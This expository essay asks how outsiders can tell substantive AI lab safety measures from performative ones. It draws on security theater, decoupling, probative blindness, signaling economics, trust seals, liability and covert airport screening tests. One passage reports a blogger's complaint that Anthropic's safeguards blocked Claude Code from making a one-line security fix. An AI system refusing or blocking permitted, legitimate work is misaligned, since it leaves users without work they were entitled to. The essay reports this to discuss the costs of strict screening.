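# Telling substantive AI lab safety measures apart from performative ones

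## What makes a safety measure performative

AI safety measures are the policies, tests and barriers that AI companies use to try to keep their models from causing serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Companies announce many of these measures, and customers, journalists and governments judge them partly on the announcements. An announcement is weak evidence because the same words can describe very different arrangements. Suppose two companies each truthfully announce that a filter now blocks dangerous requests to their models, but only the first is safer as a result. At the first company, engineers keep testing the filter against new attempts to defeat it, staff read the alerts, and a bad result delays the next launch. At the second, engineers installed the filter once, nobody reads the alerts, and managers set the launch date before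 anyone ran a test.

### The measures AI companies point to

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need stronger protection. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve describe some form of oversight and some way of updating the policy. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

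Companies use capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. In biology, for example, evaluators compare a model's answers with those of experts, or run "uplift trials" to see how much access to the model helps novices. A careless test can understate what a model can do, so seven of the companies also say they will try to draw out its full abilities.

Misuse filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block those that look dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes them as one layer of protection, alongside training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use them after release. One layer may catch what another misses, but the report notes important gaps in the evidence on how well these safeguards work in real use.

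A model's weights are the numbers that determine its outputs. Someone who steals them can run and modify the model beyond its developer's control, which is why eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison commit to protecting them. Outsiders see little of this work, since a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief.

Companies also invite outsiders to test their models, often under the name of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases and research and found it unclear what the term covers. They argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theater. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose extending outside scrutiny from the model to the company's safety and security practices.

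### Substantive and performative

A substantive safety measure lowers the probability or severity of a harm. A performative one mainly makes the lab that adopts it look careful. Both definitions depend on effects rather than intentions, so a well-meaning lab can have performative measures and a cynical lab can have substantive ones. A measure can also have both effects to different degrees, and classifying it then requires judging which effect is larger.

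People confuse performative measures with sincere measures that fail. A single failure is weak evidence that a measure is performative, since a filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred still stops the other ninety-nine. Even a filter that stops nothing is only a failed measure if the company discovers this and admits it, because the company then has no reputation to gain from it. But if the company cites that filter to customers for two years, the filter is performative, even if the company sincerely believes it works.

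Some safety measures are the reverse of performative: they are useful, but nobody sees them. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that the best defenses against terrorism are largely invisible, and names investigation, intelligence and emergency response. Feffer and Sinha likewise acknowledge that AI companies may be using red-teaming effectively behind closed doors. A careful company can therefore have a thin public record, a problem that economists study as signaling.

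Deception is also different, because it requires a company to say something it knows is false. A company can describe a performative measure accurately. It can also lie about a substantive one, for example by exaggerating how many products a working filter covers, but the filter still lowers risk.

### Security theater and its defense

Schneier recalled in a 2022 blog essay that he coined the term "security theater" in 2003 for measures that look useful but are not. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), he defined it by purpose, as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In a 2009 essay he defined it by effect, as measures that make the public feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security", which is closer to the meaning of "performative".

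The remaining difference is that security theater comforts the people at risk, while a performative measure benefits the reputation of whoever installed it. John Kelsey and Schneier discussed reputation in a short paper that Schneier excerpted on his blog in 2025. An organization sometimes needs to convince regulators, customers or a jury that it did everything possible, even when very little was possible. It then has reason to adopt whatever people consider effective, with or without evidence.

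Schneier's 2007 essay partially defends security theater. Its main example is a hospital that fitted newborns with electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm at the maternity ward door. Schneier counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years, with some 4 million births a year. That made the risk roughly 1 in 375,000, compared with an infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. The bracelets added little protection, but they were cheap, and they calmed parents when staff had to take their babies away for tests. They also protected the hospital in court, where a jury might side with a weeping mother despite the low risk. Schneier made a similar case for tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which brought an exaggerated public fear of poisoning closer to the small real risk.

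The defense works only where fear exceeds risk. Schneier thinks people more often feel safer than they are, and in those cases the same measure makes their error worse. He could side with the hospital because someone had counted the abductions. Nobody has a comparable rate for the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address, so a company that reassures the public about them cannot show that it is correcting an excessive fear.

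Reassurance may not last, either. In a commentary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, one writer argued that visible airport screening calms people mainly in the aftermath of an attack. Later, it probably makes flying seem more dangerous, and travelers who have put up with it for years come to think it must be necessary. The writer drew analogies from psychological findings, such as people's tendency to value what they have sacrificed a lot for, but offered no measurements of travelers' fears.

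Deterrence is a better argument for visible measures. Even in the 2003 book that introduced the term "security theater", Schneier conceded that it "scares off stupid attackers" and people unwilling to take a risk (quoted in TechTarget's *What is security theater?*). *Security Theatrics* (2025) provides some experimental support. A national sample of participants played attackers and chose between airport settings that differed in their visible security. Most of the features, including officers with dogs, put the participants off, but biometric scanners made a target more attractive, and the density of the queue made no appreciable difference. The participants risked nothing, so the result is better evidence of how a target looks to an attacker than of what a real attacker would do.

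Even a real deterrent may only move the attack. Mark Stewart, an infrastructure protection researcher at the University of Newcastle in Australia, told The New York Times after the bombing of Istanbul's Ataturk airport that a deterred terrorist "will just go elsewhere". Similarly, someone deterred from misusing a closed AI model could switch to one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Deterrence also depends on a penalty for trying. In 2018 Schneier objected to the airport ban on liquids partly because travelers faced no penalty for repeated attempts. An AI company that refuses a dangerous request but lets the same user keep asking has the same weakness.

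### Decoupling

Organizations keep up measures that do little, often without anyone inside intending a show, and public demand for reassurance only partly explains why. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave an older explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They distinguish an organization's formal structure, meaning its departments, positions, programs and policies, from what its staff do day to day. Society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and an organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. The organization copes by letting its daily work diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling".

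Meyer and Rowan list several signs that an organization's formal structure is decoupled from its actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and inspect lightly. They keep goals vague or define them as activities, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Data on results become hard to see. Insiders and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraudulent. Committed staff often work hard in the background to get good results.

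Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but a school graduate's education is much harder to check, and protection against a catastrophe that has never happened is harder still. Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations in the same industry to look similar on paper but differ in practice. The companies in METR's comparison share most of the listed elements, though METR also notes substantial differences. These similarities are weak evidence of decoupling, because companies facing the same dangers might well adopt the same policies in good faith.

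*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, connects decoupling with "ethics washing", which means promoting a responsible image for the sake of reputation. It counts publishing principles as ethics washing only when a company fails to turn them into regular practice. Decoupling can also occur when staff do everything a policy requires. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that audits and transparency make an ignored policy look like a moral failure, so organizations tend to carry out their policies, but the work may have little connection with the goal. They call this means-ends decoupling. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the policy would miss it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) treats ethics work in technology companies as a good candidate for means-ends decoupling.

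### Safety work and the safety of work

Safety scientists drew a similar distinction from studying industrial workplaces. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define safety work as activities done primarily to manage safety, such as audits, meetings and risk assessments. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but Rae and Provan regard it as primarily a performance. Because the safety of work is hard to measure, organizations offer evidence of safety work instead.

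*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, summarizes a model that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, and administrative safety work consists of making and following rules. Only physical safety work changes the working environment. The blogger rejects this division, and argues that safety means helping people tackle risk, which none of the four kinds captures. Still, the categories seem to match how safety staff spend their time. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organizations, and often could not state an objective for their tasks.

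Rae and Provan do not conclude that organizations should stop doing safety work, because a company that did none could not convince regulators or customers that it was doing enough, and so could not stay in business. Similarly, an AI company with excellent internal safeguards would presumably still need to publish a safety framework.

### Probative blindness

Tests and analyses need separate treatment because their purpose is to find things out. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) distinguishes three roles of safety activities. "Ensurance" improves the system directly, such as by adding a backup. "Assessment" increases knowledge of how safe the system is. "Assurance" demonstrates safety to other people. Regulators usually assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. When that assumption is wrong, the activity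 is probatively blind, meaning it produces "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

Rae and Alexander count something as a case only if it involves a specific activity, people intend or believe that the activity will provide new information about safety, and it doesn't change what decision makers believe. They exclude posters and training campaigns because nobody expects these to discover anything. They also exclude analyses that reveal a danger managers then fail to act on, because the failure there is in the response.

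The safety assessment of the Boeing 787's batteries is an example of a performative measure. In 2006 the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the result. These reviews increased confidence in GS Yuasa's conclusion without adding a test that could have shown it to be wrong. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. GS Yuasa had also scanned every battery for defects, but at a resolution too coarse to show them.

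Rae and Alexander studied four disasters, all in hindsight, and the causes they propose are hypotheses. The conditions they suspect include a strong prior belief in safety, an organization that treats finding no problems as success, and schedules that leave no time to fix any. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a related danger in frontier AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. They credit these cases with rigorous evaluation methods, but think the cases focus too much on the moment of release and cover too little of the decisions made during development. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken.

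### Three difficult cases

A filter may stop novices but not experts. Schneier made a similar point about airports in 2018, writing that basic measures deter or detect amateurs, while professionals find a way around even strict ones. Whether such a filter is substantive depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers helping novices create known threats, and the "Critical" threshold includes helping experts develop new ones. A filter that reliably stops novices is substantive against the harm covered by "High", provided that experts do not teach novices how to get around it. The same filter is performative when the company cites it as protection against experts.

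A framework that no model has yet triggered is harder to classify, because it looks the same whether or not it would work. Lack of use is not in itself a bad sign, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define at least one risk tier their model has not reached, so a compliant framework will always contain an untriggered part. Some frameworks have also had effects well short of a halt. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

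Outsiders can at least examine what the text obliges the company to do in the parts that remain untested. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) distinguishes a developer's claims from its concrete commitments, and argues that a policy is unreliable if it allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. Even binding language doesn't prove that a measure is substantive, because companies can revise a framework before a model reaches the threshold.

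Finally, an evaluation is performative as a safeguard on a release if its result could not have delayed that release. Rae and Alexander describe a close parallel on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Laboratory staff tested the well's cement four times. The first three tests showed it was unstable, and the people responsible blamed the tests. The last test ended only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well, so it was worthless as a check on the decision to pump, however competently the laboratory performed it. An AI evaluation is equally useless as a check on a launch if it finishes afterward, or if it finishes the day before and nobody is authorized to postpone. It may still be substantive in another role, if the company uses the findings to tighten its filters the following month or to plan the training of its next model. To classify an evaluation, an outsider would need to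 know which decisions were still open when the result came in, and companies seldom publish that.

### Process and outcome indicators

Process indicators are signs that an activity took place, such as a published policy, a completed training course or the number of tests run. Outcome indicators are signs of what a measure achieved, such as the share of test attempts it stopped or the losses it avoided. Rae and Alexander observe that organizations can show that safety activities happened much more easily than they can show that those activities improved safety, so they drift toward the evidence they can produce. An Australian home insulation program in which four workers died had an audit scheme. In its first phase, auditors inspected fewer than one percent of installations and looked mainly for fraud, which a count of audits would not have shown.

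Process indicators are still useful for ruling out a safety benefit. If a company ran no evaluation before a release, evaluation cannot have made that release safer, but the fact that a company ran one does not show that it did.

Outcome indicators can mislead as well. GS Yuasa's inspectors rejected less than one percent of batteries, but this low rate was not evidence of quality because their scanners could not detect the defects. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a ceremony on the rig marked seven years without a lost-time injury. That record measured everyday accidents and had little bearing on the chance of a blowout. A clean record is especially weak evidence when disasters are rare. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster at each use has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred uses without one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

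Evaluators who cannot wait for disasters can measure the share of staged attacks that a safety measure stops. TechTarget suggests using simulated break-ins to expose security theater, because a control that raises no alert during one may be there only for show. The share stopped is a real outcome indicator, but it covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.

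## Why outsiders cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones

Few outsiders see how an AI company's safeguards perform against staged attacks, so the rest have to rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish. Economists have studied this problem since 1970 in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and security researchers have applied their models to products such as firewalls and antivirus software.

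### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones, with used cars as the main example. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* gives a short version. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are lemons (bad cars) worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so that looks like a fair price. But nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on offer and the price falls to about $1,000.

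Akerlof's own version ends with no sales. The cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys.

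Buyers judge each seller by the group's average quality, so a seller who improves quality raises the whole group's reputation and gains little individually. An AI company is in the same position if customers treat all companies with a safety framework as one group. It then pays for all of its own safety work but shares the credit with careless rivals.

Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) applies the model to security products. Its example is the Secustick, a memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at Tweakers.net found that it had no such feature and did not encrypt the data. Schneier could not tell whether a competing stick was any better, since the manufacturers made the same claims. A secure stick takes longer to design and test, so an insecure one costs less, goes on sale sooner and has more features.

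AI companies want customers to come back, so they must protect their reputations in a way that someone selling a single used car need not. But this gives them reason to be careful only about faults that customers eventually discover. A car's owner discovers its faults by driving it. Someone who uses a chatbot for two years learns whether it writes good code, but not whether it would have helped a stranger make a weapon.

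### Hidden information, hidden action and losses to others

Anderson and Moore distinguish hidden information, such as the quality of the used cars, from hidden action, which is what someone does when the other party can't watch, as when an insured driver takes more risks. With AI companies, outsiders face both problems. They don't know what share of dangerous requests a company's filter stops (hidden information), or whether anyone reads the filter's alerts (hidden action). A single good test can settle the first question for a while, but outsiders learn little from it about the second. A filter that does well in March may do badly by September if the engineers who maintained it have moved to another project.

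Security also suffers because the people who could prevent a loss often don't bear it. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 2000 that a computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the disk, but is less likely to pay to stop one from using the computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model's help would mostly be strangers to both the company and its customers. Better information would not solve this part of the problem, since a customer who knew which company was more careful might still choose the cheaper or more permissive one.

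Some kinds of protection also depend on the least careful participant. Anderson and Moore retell the economist Jack Hirshleifer's story of an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood defenses, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. In such cases, adding participants makes the protection less reliable. Misuse of AI is partly like this, because a person looking for dangerous help needs only one capable model that will give it. A company may reason that its own strictness prevents little harm as long as others are lax.

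### What makes a signal informative

In economics, a signal is an observable act from which others infer a quality they cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when signals are reliable. Employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Education distinguishes the productive applicants only if it is less of a burden for them than for the others, counting time and effort as well as money. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

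The condition for a signal to separate careful companies from careless ones is therefore that it costs the careless company more than being believed is worth, and the careful company less:

cost to the careful company < value of being believed < cost to the careless company

Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to any company, in extra sales and lighter regulation. Publishing a safety policy costs a careful company 1 and a careless one 2, because the careless one has to invent procedures it doesn't have. The careful company gains 9 and the careless one gains 8, so both publish and outsiders learn nothing. Accepting unannounced tests costs the careful company 3 and the careless one 15, which includes the embarrassment of failing and the repairs it has put off. The careful company would gain 7 by accepting and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful one accepts, and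 outsiders can tell them apart.

If the value of being believed rises to 20 in this example, the careless company gains 5 by accepting the tests, so it accepts them. A signal that separated careful companies from careless ones when little money was at stake may therefore fail once large government contracts depend on it, unless companies also lose more by failing.

Spence's original example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, any required level between 1 and 2 separates the groups. Below 1, the less productive workers would get the education too, and above 2, neither group would.

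Education in this example teaches nothing useful, yet it is a perfectly informative signal. A measure can therefore be informative without being substantive. For example, an AI company could prove that it is careful through an expensive exercise that makes nobody safer.

Signals can also be wasteful. If half of the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. If employers require an education level of 1.5 for the higher wage of 2, the productive workers spend 0.75 on education and keep 1.25, while the others earn 1, so everyone is worse off. AI companies could likewise spend heavily to prove they are careful without making anything safer, although a test that also finds faults to repair wastes less.

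Spence also noted that a signal may work for some jobs and not others, because how hard it is to acquire may be related to one ability but not to another. A company with hundreds of safety staff can produce a long safety report more easily than a small company can, whether or not it is more careful, so the report may mostly signal size. The security researcher Adam Shostack wrote in *Security Signaling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that a signal should be easy to read and hard to fake. He cited research showing that website privacy policies are hard to read and easy to cheat on.

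### How much a common sign reveals

Signs seldom separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly, so it helps to measure how informative each sign is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the share of careful companies that show the sign divided by the share of careless companies that show it. A sign with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way, while a ratio above 1 means the sign is evidence that a company is careful.

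Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 98 percent of careful companies and 95 percent of careless ones publish a safety policy. Careful companies are then only about 1.03 times as likely to publish one, so finding a policy raises the chance that the company is careful from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Now suppose that 60 percent of careful companies accept unannounced tests, but only 5 percent of careless ones do. Careful companies are then 12 times as likely to accept the tests, so learning that a company accepts them raises the chance that it is careful from 50 percent to about 92 percent.

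Even when nearly every company has a policy, the lack of one can be revealing. In the same invented example, 2 percent of careful companies and 5 percent of careless ones have no policy, so the chance that a company is careful falls to about 29 percent if it has none. A legal duty to publish a policy, such as California's, brings the shares of careful and careless companies that have one even closer together. The details of the policy may tell outsiders more, if careless companies avoid commitments that they would find expensive to keep.

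### Trust seals that attracted the wrong websites

A sign can even have a ratio below 1, meaning it counts against whoever displays it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known company certifying websites. Adverse selection means the worst candidates are the most eager to take part, as when sick people buy the most health insurance. TRUSTe relied mainly on websites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. A seal that is easy to get and makes visitors more trusting appeals most to websites that people would otherwise have reason to distrust.

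To measure independently which websites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that websites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman applied the results to about half a million of the most visited websites.

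| | Websites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Websites with the seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. About 0.17 percent of the trustworthy websites had the seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew nothing else about a website should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

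The association could instead arise because websites with seals are more complicated and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman repeated the analysis using only websites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was weaker but still statistically significant. The association also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (The 5.4 percent above covers only members among the most visited websites.) Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse websites could exploit until users noticed.

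TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified website had to make changes before being certified. Both claims could be true and certified websites could still be worse than average, if they started out much worse. TRUSTe's stronger objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe's seal did not limit how many emails a website could send or what software it could offer, so a website could keep all its promises to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

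The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that settled the case and barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, had stricter entry requirements. About 1 percent of the websites with that seal (3 of 287) were untrustworthy, but the difference from other websites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the program to new applicants. Edelman attributed the closure to the small number of websites that had joined. Certifiers collect fees from the websites they approve, so stricter standards reduce their income.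 Auditors of AI companies have the same conflict of interest.

In theory, good sellers don't need a seal of approval if they can easily prove their quality. The best seller does so first, the second best follows to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst seller has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the process often stops partway, because sellers publish favorable results and bury or complicate the others.

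Erlei and colleagues also tested disclosure in an experiment. Participants made decisions over ten rounds and could delegate each one to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants with no information about the systems used them too little when poor ones were rare and too much when they were common. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data. This partial information offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it helped less when most of the pool was poor. The researchers supplied the scores themselves, so the result is better evidence for requiring honest figures than for relying on whatever AI companies volunteer.

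### When the company does not know either

All of this assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security usually don't. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it will reduce burglaries, and the manufacturer can do little better. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, because real burglars differ in skill and look for gaps the test missed. Grigg calls goods "silver bullets" when people present them as effective but neither buyers nor sellers have enough information to know whether they are. Anderson and Moore agree that security can be worse than a market for lemons, because software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are.

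If nobody knows what works, a company will probably worry most about blame after a breach. Grigg gives the example of three companies that each use a different security product. When one suffers a breach, the other two tell customers that they are safe because they use something else, and the breached company loses more from the bad publicity than from the breach. Each company can protect itself from this by buying all three products. If the products are cheap enough, all three companies do, and the shared set becomes known as "best practices".

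After that, a company that tries a new measure invites criticism if the measure fails, even if it is better on average. Rivals would also rather ridicule the measure than pay to adopt it. Grigg expects practices to change slowly and then all at once, when the whole group moves. The essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Grigg knew of no study that had tested whether sellers of security really are better informed than buyers.

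Grigg's view seems partly right for AI companies. Managers can find out whether anyone reads the alerts, so the level of care is hidden mainly from outsiders. But even the people who built a safeguard are uncertain how well it would hold up against a determined and inventive attacker, so a company's confidence in its safeguards is weak evidence that they work. Herding is another possible explanation for why the twelve safety frameworks METR compared share so many elements.

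The worked example would also change if neither company knew whether its safeguards were good and each thought the chances were even. Unannounced tests cost 3 with good safeguards and 15 with bad ones, so each company would expect a cost of 9. Being believed is still worth 10, so both would accept the tests. If they instead put the chance of bad safeguards at 60 percent, the expected cost would be 10.2 and both would refuse. In either case, the decision would reflect the company's confidence rather than the quality of its safeguards. To judge that quality, outsiders would have to see the test results, which the company wouldn't know in advance either.

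Grigg's preferred remedies are to share more information and to reduce the disadvantages of disclosure relative to secrecy. The main example is a California law that, from the early 2000s, required companies that lost people's identity data to notify those people. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a major breach, and a wave of similar disclosures followed within the month. Grigg thinks such breaches had been normal all along and companies had been hiding them.

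### Competition against strict screening

Even a company that knows its safeguards work may lose business because of them. Screening that stops more of the dangerous requests will usually stop more harmless ones too, and honest customers notice. Schneier recalls that more than a hundred firewall products once competed, and that the winners were those that were easy to set up and didn't annoy users, rather than the most secure. Companies that make DNA to order similarly fear losing customers to less strict competitors.

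techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account of the customer's side. The blogger, a software engineer, asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the blogger was working on. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards blocked the work. An exemption would have meant waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up special protections against data retention, with no guarantee of approval. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens or whether customers leave as a result. But a customer whose work is blocked knows exactly what the safeguard cost, while nobody can point to the attack that it may have prevented.

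Competition to build the most capable model adds to the pressure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model of two AI companies whose systems can advance faster than safety research. The further the systems get ahead of the research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Holding back is easier to sustain when that risk is higher, when safety research moves faster, and when the companies care more about future profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews earlier models and reports that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. A company that can't see whether its rival is holding back has reason to suspect that the rival isn't, which helps explain why some companies make their pledges to pause conditional on what rivals do.

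Competition doesn't always reduce safety, however. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several businesses that build products on one company's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so one with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. But the company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making the model safer.

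Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The travel agencies compete on safety because they bear the cost of accidents. But when the harm falls on strangers, a company that prevents it gains no such advantage over its rivals.

### What liability changes

Liability makes a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. Suppose that strict screening would cost an AI company 4 in lost sales and prevent an average of 20 in harm to strangers. If the company has to pay for a tenth of that harm, strict screening saves it only 2, so it stays lax. If it has to pay for half, strict screening saves it 10, which gives it a selfish reason to screen strictly. A company that is liable when its rivals are not still risks losing customers to them.

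Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. When American customers disputed a card payment, the bank had to refund them or show that they were trying to cheat. British banks could generally say that their system was secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Other differences between the two countries may also have played a part, but the comparison does show that heavy spending on security is not a reliable sign of care.

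Liability also strengthens the herding that Grigg describes if courts ask only whether a company did what others in its industry do, because copying them is then the safest legal strategy. A company that must pay for the harm it causes, even if it followed the usual practices, has more reason to find out whether they work.

A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, even if it causes a disaster that costs a hundred times more, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises this problem for AI companies, many of which are startups that spend far more than they earn and may care more about surviving the next year than about liability. It proposes requiring them to carry insurance, in the expectation that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures.

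Insurers would face the same hidden information and hidden action as everyone else, but they would have money at stake and could demand access as a condition of coverage. Anderson and Moore describe insurers sending experts to examine a client's computer systems and learning to price the risks more accurately over time. To learn this, insurers need a steady supply of claims, which they have for car accidents but would not have for AI catastrophes.

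## What covert tests of screening systems have found

In a covert test, authorized testers pose as ordinary passengers, customers or applicants and try to get something past a screening system whose staff do not know about the test. These tests produce small, harmless failures that people can count and learn from before a catastrophe happens. The testers' success rate is an outcome indicator that does not depend on anything the tested organization publishes. Testers have counted these failures at American airports and among sellers of radioactive material, firms that set up companies for clients, and DNA manufacturers.

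### Airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general audits it and sends undercover testers through its checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, letting through mock explosives or banned weapons. The journalists got the figure from officials who knew the inspector general's report. The department keeps the full results classified, so outsiders cannot check how the testers chose airports or what they counted as a failure.

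The department replied that its secretary had immediately ordered changes and that several were already in place. Officials added that airports have other layers of security, including bomb-sniffing dogs. But at a U.S. House hearing, a member read out the inspector general's finding that tests in September 2015 had exposed faults in technology, procedures and staff, with "layers of security simply missing".

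John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, had raised a different objection in 2013, calling the testers "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures exactly and could prepare items that no real terrorist could. A 96 percent failure rate against people with inside knowledge therefore does not imply that an ordinary smuggler would succeed 96 percent of the time.

The TSA had little reason to be surprised. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results. The tests had therefore found weaknesses, and the problem was how the agency responded to them. Fishel and colleagues describe an earlier review of checked baggage, which found no noticeable improvement since 2009 even though the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million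 on training.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG (2017), reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no figures. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats a failure rate of around 80 percent, which ABC News got from an unnamed source. The TSA accepted the findings and promised to carry out the recommendations. The public does not know how many tests the 80 percent figure covers or whether they were as hard as the earlier ones, so the fall from 96 percent may not mean that screening improved.

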